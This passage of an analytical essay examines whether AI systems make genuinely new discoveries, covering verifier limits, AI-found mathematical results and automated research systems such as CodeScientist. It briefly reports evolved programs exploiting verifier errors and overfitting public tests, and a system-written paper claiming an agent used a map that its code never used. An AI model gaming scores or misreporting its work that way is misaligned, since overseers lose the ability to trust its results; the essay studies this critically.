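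However, people can define a space of possibilities without knowing what is in it. The rules of chess, for example, define every possible game. AlphaEvolve's space is also much less restrictive than FunSearch's, because AlphaEvolve can rewrite any part of a program that the user marks, including the search method. A general programming language can express any procedure a computer can carry out. In practice, the verifier sets the tighter limit, because it determines which procedures count as progress.

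People do not have to write every verifier either. In the travel-planning experiment, the language model listed the kinds of critic the task needed, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for many of them. Somebody still has to decide that the goal is a good trip. But most mathematicians and engineers spend most of their time on problems that other people have posed, so a system that works only on problems it is given could still do a large share of their work. It would not be the machine Hassabis asked for, one that could invent Go.

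### When there is no good verifier

The most serious practical limit is that reliable automatic tests exist for only some kinds of work. No program can reliably tell whether a novel is good or a theory of history is right, although one can check a cap set in a fraction of a second. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments, because it depends on automatic scoring. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that a mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who can certify it.

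Even when a verifier makes few errors, most of the proposals it accepts can be wrong. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct proposal but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted proposals are correct. A more powerful search doesn't help, because it also finds more of the wrong proposals. The search also increasingly exploits the verifier's errors, because wrong programs that get high scores go into later prompts.

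Pelleriti and colleagues saw this in programming contests with both public and hidden tests. The systems evolved their programs using the public scores. Scoring the same programs on the hidden tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its result on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same hidden tests.

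This objection correctly predicts that the systems have done best in mathematics, programming and the design of computer systems. But it doesn't support the idea that models can only interpolate, because the supply of tests limits what the systems can do and would limit a perfectly original model just as much. The limit also shifts as people build new tests. For example, languages that let a computer check each step of a proof have made it possible to test much of the mathematics that has no simple numerical score.

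### What a person brings to feedback

Some critics think people are too optimistic about these loops because they know how much feedback improves their own thinking and expect it to do the same for a model. A person whose experiment fails may see an analogy with something from years ago, form a new concept to explain the failure, and remember the lesson for life. Feedback helps in these ways only because the person already has the abilities to use it. If a model lacks those abilities, the critics say, connecting it to a verifier won't supply them.

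Others reply that models mainly lack long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, which developers could add. The critics say this repeats the same mistake, because it assumes that adding one more component will produce all the other abilities.

There is some evidence on both sides of this claim about ability. Greenblatt showed GPT-4o the actual output of its failed programs and had it correct them. About 3,000 corrections raised the score from 37% to 50%. He estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs, even with his best prompt, so the feedback clearly helped the model a lot.

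However, Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five turns before. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A programmer would usually remember removing a line because it didn't help, but the model has only what the controller puts in the prompt. The controller may therefore be partly responsible, and they suggest showing the model which lines it has already deleted.

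A model in this loop doesn't have to use feedback as well as a person does. It can make progress as long as improvements turn up often enough for the verifier to find them, and a fast computer can make up for much of what the model forgets. How far this can go depends on how much time and computing each test takes. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate, but it still needs thousands of candidates. A scientist whose experiments each take a month has to learn much more from every failure.

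## How new are the discoveries AI systems have made?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly found better answers to problems with a numerical score. Since May 2026, AI systems have also settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. People who think models only interpolate can accept that these results are correct and still deny that they are new in a way that matters. Almost any discovery looks like a recombination once someone has explained it, so judging fairly requires first defining what would count as new.

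### Four tests

Each version of the claim rules out a different kind of result:

| Test | Version of the claim that it would refute |
|---|---|
| New result: a correct answer that is not in the training data | AI repeats what it has read, with small changes |
| Missed result: an answer that experts had tried and failed to reach | AI can't get further than people with the same knowledge |
| New method: a technique nobody had used before | AI only rearranges known techniques |
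| New concept: an idea that other people go on to build on | AI can't add to the space of ideas |

The tests get harder from top to bottom. A solution to a well-known open problem nearly always counts as a new result, because specialists would usually know if somebody had already published one. Whether it also counts as a missed result depends on how hard experts had tried to solve the problem, and many open problems have attracted little effort. Deciding whether a method is new requires judging how closely it may resemble earlier methods. A new concept takes time to recognise because other people have to find a use for it.

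No discovery can test the geometric claim, because nobody has specified a space in which a proof would lie inside or outside the hull of earlier proofs.

### A compiler with an inherited mistake

Howard's main example of interpolation is the C compiler Claude wrote. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Anthropic described this compiler as a clean-room implementation, which normally means that its author has not seen the code of existing ones. According to Howard, Anthropic's reasoning was that Claude had no access to any compiler's source code during the project and wrote in Rust, a language the leading C compiler does not use.

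Howard thinks this misunderstands how language models work. The leading compiler is Clang, which Chris Lattner built on top of his earlier LLVM software. Claude's training data contained many copies of Lattner's code, and Howard calls rewriting it in Rust "a style transfer problem".

His evidence is a shared mistake. Lattner told him that Claude's compiler and LLVM both do something in a way that Lattner now regards as an error, and that no other compiler does it that way. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared good ideas, because two programmers may arrive at the same sensible design independently.

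Howard is probably right that part of the design came from LLVM, but one inherited mistake doesn't show how much of the rest Claude copied. "Clean-room" is still a misleading name for work by an author who has read the original. The project could have passed only the easiest test, because people had already written many C compilers and the aim was to reproduce the behaviour of a fixed language. The model recombined what it had learned, and the task required little else.

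### New records from known techniques

Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, often short questions about whole numbers or points in the plane, and by March 2026 AI systems had solved several. Mathematicians also told Howard that some of the solutions were new, but that the models had found them by combining closely related results that people had already worked out. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, describes the ones AI systems solved first as much easier than the famous ones. In April he published a list of ten important Erdős problems because some people had concluded from the AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivialities nobody had bothered to try.

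The recent records for elliptic curves are a harder case. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 27 − 2 = 25. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 129/100, which gives another solution, and repeating the construction gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite set of exceptions. This curve has rank 1.

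Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The curves are new, and they also count as missed results because specialists had been looking for them. But the method was not new, and nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit. The records show that recombination can take a system past the best human result, but they give no reason to think that the system did anything other than recombine.

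### The unit distance conjecture

One problem on Bloom's list stayed open for only another month. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. With a spacing of 1/5, each point far from the edge is one unit from 12 others. Four are five steps away along its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√325, the number rises to 24, because 325 is the sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²).

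Larger grids allow more partners per point, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for every fixed ε above zero, any arrangement of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε above zero.

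Nine mathematicians checked the proof, and *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version along with their opinions of it. Their simplest example has an ε of about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised ε to 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America. The Decoder says this means roughly one percent more pairs than proportional growth would give each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, the number of partners per point doubles when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10^21. The gain matters because, under the conjecture, no fixed gain of this kind was possible.

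The model's construction starts from Erdős's. Mathematicians can write the points of a grid as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Primes such as 5 and 13 split into two factors in this number system (5 is (2 + i)(2 − i)), which is why some numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system. The model instead used a fixed set of primes and an infinite sequence of larger number systems, called number fields of increasing degree. Each behaves like a grid in many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives the final arrangement of points.

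This works only if the fixed primes keep splitting while another quantity, the root discriminant, stays bounded. Golod and Shafarevich developed the theory for such sequences in the 1960s, and others had already used the sequences to design codes and pack spheres. A counting step in the proof resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

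Several of the nine explain why nobody had done this. Sawin points out that the natural generalisation, choosing one larger number system and letting the grid grow, gives exactly Erdős's bound for every system, so nothing suggested that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work. Most others had tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

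Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning, which shows part of how it reached the result, and found that the model spent most of it trying to construct a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. People chose the problem and helped improve the presentation afterwards, but the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt. Its argument was harder than necessary. A stronger published result would have let it use arbitrarily many splitting primes, and Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough.

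By most standards, mathematicians missed this result, since Noga Alon believes that everyone in the field had thought about the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks their failure to find it is less significant than it seems, because experts with the right mix of knowledge would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble those experts. If Wood is right, as she may well be, the model's advantage was its breadth and persistence.

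Alon and colleagues emphasise different aspects of the method. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom calls the construction a natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it brings no powerful new tools to geometry. The result refutes the claim that a model can't get past the point where experts stopped, but not the claim that models do so by combining known techniques.

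### How long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon "be all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

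He then suggested a way to measure the difference. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty of the proof is something like

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert who lacks the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. It adds about a thousand for a 10-bit hint and about a billion for a 30-bit hint.

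For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That is one bit of information, though Gowers would count it as more because it is so surprising. The second would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert might still need more hints, but Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short. He thinks an expert would have needed a much longer series to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem. That proof brought several unexpected tools into the subject.

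This makes the argument about recombination a question of degree. The more hints a proof needs, and the more surprising they are, the further it is from what experts already know. Gowers says he is speculating, and nobody has measured either proof in this way. He saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it searched through possible hints less efficiently than people do. He bet that AI would soon solve problems that mathematicians would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

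### A counterexample that nobody could explain at first

The next famous result was also a counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one such map takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second number reverses it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is never zero must be reversible as a whole.

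On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that is not. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem and that Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the World Cup final. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place. The last of its three formulas is

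2x − 3x²y − x³z

This gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point and 0 for the other two. The remaining formulas are longer but just as easy to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

The model can't have found this answer in its training data, because the problem was open. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, a couple of days after the discovery, Claude was asked what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample, and it replied that nobody had found one.

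Blind search is also an unlikely explanation. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worked through the result in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map like this could contain more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Tao's post also gives a geometric explanation, which people found afterwards. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) arises in three ways, because any one of its factors can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic. Multiplication is therefore a three-to-one map, and the cubic alone doesn't determine which linear and quadratic polynomials were multiplied. But a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly,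 so if the original linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, someone who knows them can still tell which factor each new root belongs to. The map is then reversible locally.

The remaining difficulty is that these pairs of polynomials form a curved space, while the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao shows that one particular three-dimensional slice is equivalent to flat space. He has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this and calls it a miracle.

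The counterexample can be explained largely with old ideas, but that explanation came later, so it doesn't show that the model combined those ideas. The model may have taken a different route. Byrnes understood that Anthropic had not released the model's reasoning. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that AI systems don't explain their answers, and try to work out why the map contains the terms it does. This case clearly passes the first two tests, but there is too little evidence about how the model found the counterexample to apply the test of a new method.

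### Beating the fast Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. For n measurements, the obvious calculation takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about n log n. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published in October 2026. They compute the transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer steps than n log n. In a note on the multiplication algorithm, David Harvey wrote that experts had widely believed n log n was the best possible.

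OpenAI's second result, on 24 November, settled the question for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. The best such circuit needs about

n × √(log n)

operations. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root about 4.5, though these formulas leave out constant factors that could cancel the gain in practice. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) that a computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify.

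An algorithm is a method, so a faster one counts as a new method, at least as a whole, even if every part of it is familiar. The second result is also harder to attribute to luck than a counterexample, because a proof that no circuit can use fewer operations has to cover every possible circuit. Gowers was relieved in May because AI systems had not produced proofs like this.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

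On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers a decades-old question about linear operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space of two or more dimensions has an invariant subspace like this. The question was whether the same is true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. The paper constructs an operator there that has none.

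The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed such operators on more general spaces in the twentieth century, so looking for a counterexample was not a new idea. But specialists had long tried to settle the Hilbert space case, so this is a clear example of a result they had missed.

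It also seems to belong to a category that Daniel Litt, another of the nine, described in May. A few well-known problems, such as the sensitivity conjecture in computer science, had gone unsolved for a long time before someone found a short, clever argument. Litt thought such cases had been rare and suspected that AI would soon reveal quite a few more. He suggested that people miss these arguments because they come to believe the wrong answer, or because the solution uses ideas from a field they don't know. Mathematicians have had only days to study Claude's operator, which is too little time to judge its method.

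### The Riemann hypothesis

If AI companies try thousands of problems and publish the successes, those will tend to be problems that happen to suit AI. Litt points out that the best autonomous results came from working through entire lists. Wood adds that readers don't see how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection, because people had named it in advance as a problem AI would find very hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky making this point.

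Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include this one, by the end of 2026. In October Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. These forecasts were specific and made in advance, so everyone could see them fail. A claim that a model was interpolating can't fail this way if people make it only after seeing the model's answer.

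The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers s and ask where it equals zero. Riemann conjectured that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, a simple formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error not much larger than √x.

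On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he had worked on with Claude and published as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. A 76,000-line version followed within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too.

Alpöge's own account shows where some of the ideas came from. He describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's approach uses the fact that a polynomial of degree D can't have too many roots. If it has N roots and each one counts m times, then N × m is at most D, so

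N ≤ D / m

The number m is the multiplicity, and a high multiplicity gives a strong bound. Differentiating a polynomial reveals the multiplicity of its roots. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which is why Stepanov's argument did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would replace one extra count of a root, and the chain for a sum of length X would have √X links. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the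 finish line".

Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both already in the literature. Using thousands of theta lifts to imitate a missing part of Stepanov's argument is the best candidate among these cases for a new method. In March Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof seems to make such a connection, and Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far seen no new type of mathematics in it.

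Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, tried to measure this by sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of its links joining different fields. The figures are rough because he sorted the steps automatically, relying largely on file names. They also can't distinguish recombination from invention, because a new connection between fields produces the same cross-links as a combination of old results. Zador compares the AI's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could.

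Humans contributed more to this proof than to the unit distance disproof. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he chose the setting in which Claude made its suggestions. This is close to what Budd and Scarfe call the supervisor illusion, although Alpöge credits Claude with steps he says he could not have supplied. The proof is the strongest of these results, but because of his contribution it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance disproof is.

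### Will anyone build on the results?

Zador reports that many mathematicians call proofs of this kind sterile because they settle a question without giving anyone new understanding. Williams writes that the Riemann proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas for other areas. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move.

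An AI result that seems to offer no new ideas may still lead to some later. The Jacobian counterexample looked like a pure coincidence when Alpöge posted it, but Tao published a readable explanation the next day. An earlier AI proof concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and states only that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, and quotes one mathematician who called the implications "staggering". Alpöge also writes that he recognised one of OpenAI's earlier arguments as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity, the part that his own proof had to replace.

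These are early signs that people can build on what AI systems find. But they don't amount to a new concept as the fourth test defines it, which would be something like a group or a limit, useful beyond the problem that led to it.

### Small steps in an old structure

Byrnes argues that a language model absorbs the whole structure of existing mathematics by imitation and then adds a little at the end, whereas people went from having no number theory to some of the deepest theories in modern mathematics in about two hundred years. This objection is more durable than the claim that AI can't find anything new. Mathematicians who study a result like the unit distance disproof can quickly fit it into concepts they already have. Byrnes thinks this is more like learning somebody's name than spending years mastering a new subject. He contrasts such results with AlphaZero's self-taught knowledge of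 Go.

The Riemann proof is a partial exception, since nobody quickly fitted it into what they already knew. But a proof can be hard to follow because of its length, even if it uses only familiar concepts. Alpöge expects other people to simplify this one massively. If they produce a short argument in familiar terms, Byrnes's description will fit this case too.

Defenders of the models reply that most human discovery works the same way. Suppose a problem needs five ideas. When only three exist, somebody has to notice that those three are relevant and invent the other two. Once all five are in print, anyone who reads widely enough can combine them. This would explain why several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft of a different Riemann proof without AI. Mathematicians are still working through the draft, which is more than 900 pages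 long and which Masullo says is far from ready.

On this view, a model trained on the whole literature has its greatest advantage when all the ideas needed to solve a problem have already been published. That seems to have been true of the unit distance conjecture. The MAA remarks that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity, even though the strategies were known.

The reply convincingly defends the individual results. Very few mathematicians add more than a small step to existing work, so a standard that excludes these discoveries would also exclude most published mathematics. But the reply doesn't fully answer Byrnes, who compares AI with mathematicians as a community. Their small steps accumulated into new subjects because they chose which questions to ask and kept returning to the concepts that proved useful.

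People posed all the problems discussed here, some of them generations ago. Gowers notes that mathematicians also build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions, and he guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at these too. Litt's field, arithmetic geometry, depends more on long research programmes than on separate problems. In May he wrote that AI had so far had minimal impact there, but that he did not expect this to last long.

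## Can AI systems run experiments and learn from them?

A proof follows from definitions and axioms that a model has already read. Someone can therefore always say the answer was implicit in the training data, but they can't say this about an experiment whose outcome nobody knows yet. A model may predict the outcome, but only running the experiment shows whether the prediction was right.

Even a thermometer connected to a computer can record new facts. The harder parts of experimental work are choosing a question worth answering, testing it properly, and using the result to decide what to do next. An experiment with a predictable result teaches very little. If a model assigns 95% probability to one of two possible outcomes, the experiment provides 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if it assigns them equal probability.

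### One idea from start to finish

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does most of this work in one small field, the behaviour of AI agents in text-based virtual worlds. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The researchers supplied 57 recent papers and ten pieces of example code for tasks such as calling a language model or drawing a graph. The model produced ideas from two randomly chosen papers and summaries of the code, with instructions to combine ideas, extend them or challenge their assumptions. The summaries kept its proposals feasible; an earlier version had mostly proposed experiments too complex or open-ended for the system to carry out.

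One of the papers measured how accurately language models predict what will happen next in a virtual world. CodeScientist proposed testing whether a model's confidence in such predictions matches its accuracy. An expert picked this idea from a long list and commented that a language model should mark the answers, because simple text matching would reject correct answers that were worded differently.

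The system then planned to test GPT-4o mini on a cooking game, first in a pilot of 3 games with 10 steps each and then in 50 games with 25 steps each. The system did not have the original paper's data, so it made its own by taking random actions in a game and recording the results.

Next, the model wrote the code and a separate program ran it. The model read the output and error messages, corrected the code and tried again, for up to 25 rounds. When the pilot worked, the system ran the full experiment and wrote a report. It repeated the process five times from the same plan, because the model wrote different code each time.

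In Jansen and colleagues' worked example, confidence accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.21). The system had predicted a correlation, so it counted this as support for its prediction. The human experts thought the interesting finding was how weak the correlation was.

CodeScientist revised its code during a run, but it did not use the results to revise its ideas. It kept drawing new ideas from the same papers and code examples.

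### How many findings survived?

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Ideas the system generated | about 2,000 |
| Ideas an expert selected for testing | 50 |
| Ideas with a result the system flagged as interesting | 19 |
| Findings that most of three outside reviewers accepted | 13 |
| Findings that also survived a code review and a larger rerun | 6 |

The outside reviewers read only the papers that CodeScientist wrote. One of the researchers then read the code and rejected seven more findings. Three of these were improvements that disappeared with more samples. In another case, the paper reported that an agent did better when it built a map of relationships and checked it before use. The code built the map, but the agent never used it and chose its actions at random. Such errors are hard to find because they may involve a single line in a 500-line program.

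CodeScientist flagged an idea if any of its five runs looked interesting, so chance alone could produce many false findings. If an idea is wrong and each run has a 5% chance of seeming to confirm it, at least one of the five will seem to confirm it 23% of the time.

Two of the surviving findings are that language models are bad at choosing resistors whose values add up to a given total, and that they predict simple yes-or-no facts about a virtual world better than facts that include text. The reviewers considered the findings incremental at best. Jansen and colleagues agree, and say they have no data on whether more ideas or riskier ones would lead to anything more important.

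The 250 runs cost an average of $4.23 each, or about $180 for each surviving finding, not counting the experts' time. In a pilot without human input, 100 ideas yielded only two findings that passed the internal review. When the system repeated the main experiment without the expert's comments, it found four of the six surviving findings again. These samples are small, but the results fit Budd and Scarfe's view that a supervisor's judgement raises the quality of a model's work.

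CodeScientist's six findings were not in the papers it started from, so they still refute the claim that AI can only repeat what it has read. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI only recombines what it has read, because most of CodeScientist's ideas were some version of applying a known method to a known test.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford compared research ideas from models and people in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 experts in language processing for one idea each and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a similar style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from the system.

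The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, and as slightly less feasible. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were clearly different from one another. Most of the experts came up with their ideas specifically for the study, so these were probably not their best.

The same researchers then tested how well the ideas worked in practice, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas from both groups to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's advantage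 disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

An idea can therefore look original mainly because nobody has yet found its flaws. This makes it unreliable to judge a model's creativity from its proposals, whether the judge is impressed or not. It also suggests that the model was bad at predicting which ideas would work, and that a system could partly make up for this by running small experiments on many ideas and dropping the failures.

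### Research inside the companies

Models have improved a lot since these studies. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time.

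A follow-up report in November estimated how often agents completed tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

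OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The change could bias the figures in either direction, because researchers may choose easier tasks once they learn what agents do well, or harder ones once they trust them. OpenAI also updated its method for the November figures. In September, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

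Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is not comparable with OpenAI's 46% because Anthropic estimated a share of all the work, while OpenAI estimated a success rate on tasks that researchers had chosen to hand over.

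Neither figure shows that a model can direct research. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The companies' agents mostly carry out and analyse experiments that people want done, which is a large part of scientific work but the part that requires the least originality.

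### Proteins that nobody had made

Experiments on software require few resources, and the agent can often run them itself. Biology is a harder test because a design has to work in the physical world. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and some drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. Biologists usually design new binding proteins with specialised models such as RFdiffusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design them too.

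For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support this. The company Onava made and tested the designs, with the results that 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports:

| What the models designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of small proteins to bind five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
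| New sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New sequences for fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

In the first test, GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes. Specialised models chose the amino acids that should fold into those shapes and selected the candidates for the laboratory. The 35 successes therefore came from several models together, and the test doesn't separate their contributions. The redesigned antibodies are better evidence that GPT-6.2 can choose sequences itself, but that task was easier because the original antibodies already bound their targets.

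The 10.9% is lower than the 19% that RFdiffusion's developers reported in their original paper, but the comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for the immune protein IL-17A and only one for TrkA. Binding is also just an early step towards a drug, which has to be stable, safe and effective.

On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required structure, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. oaoage notes that memorisation may have affected some benchmarks. Memorisation is less likely to explain the laboratory results, although the training data presumably included a lot about how known proteins bind the same targets.

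These results show that a model trained mostly on text and code can help design molecules that work in the physical world. But they are evidence about prediction rather than about learning from experiments. The second round of tests was a different task, not a second attempt by a model that had studied its 287 failures.

### Why Byrnes thinks imitation cannot teach learning

If the model had derived a new principle of protein design from those failures, the principle would be in its prompt or notes, and its weights would stay the same. A biologist who made the same discovery would think differently about other proteins afterward.

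Steven Byrnes, who thinks current models get most of their ability from imitation, regards their lack of continual learning as a basic limit. He means the kind of learning AlphaZero did over millions of games, or that a person does over twenty years in a new career. Such learners acquire new ways of understanding their subject, and each new skill makes further skills possible. Keeping track of new information, such as a user's favourite colour, doesn't count. He points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

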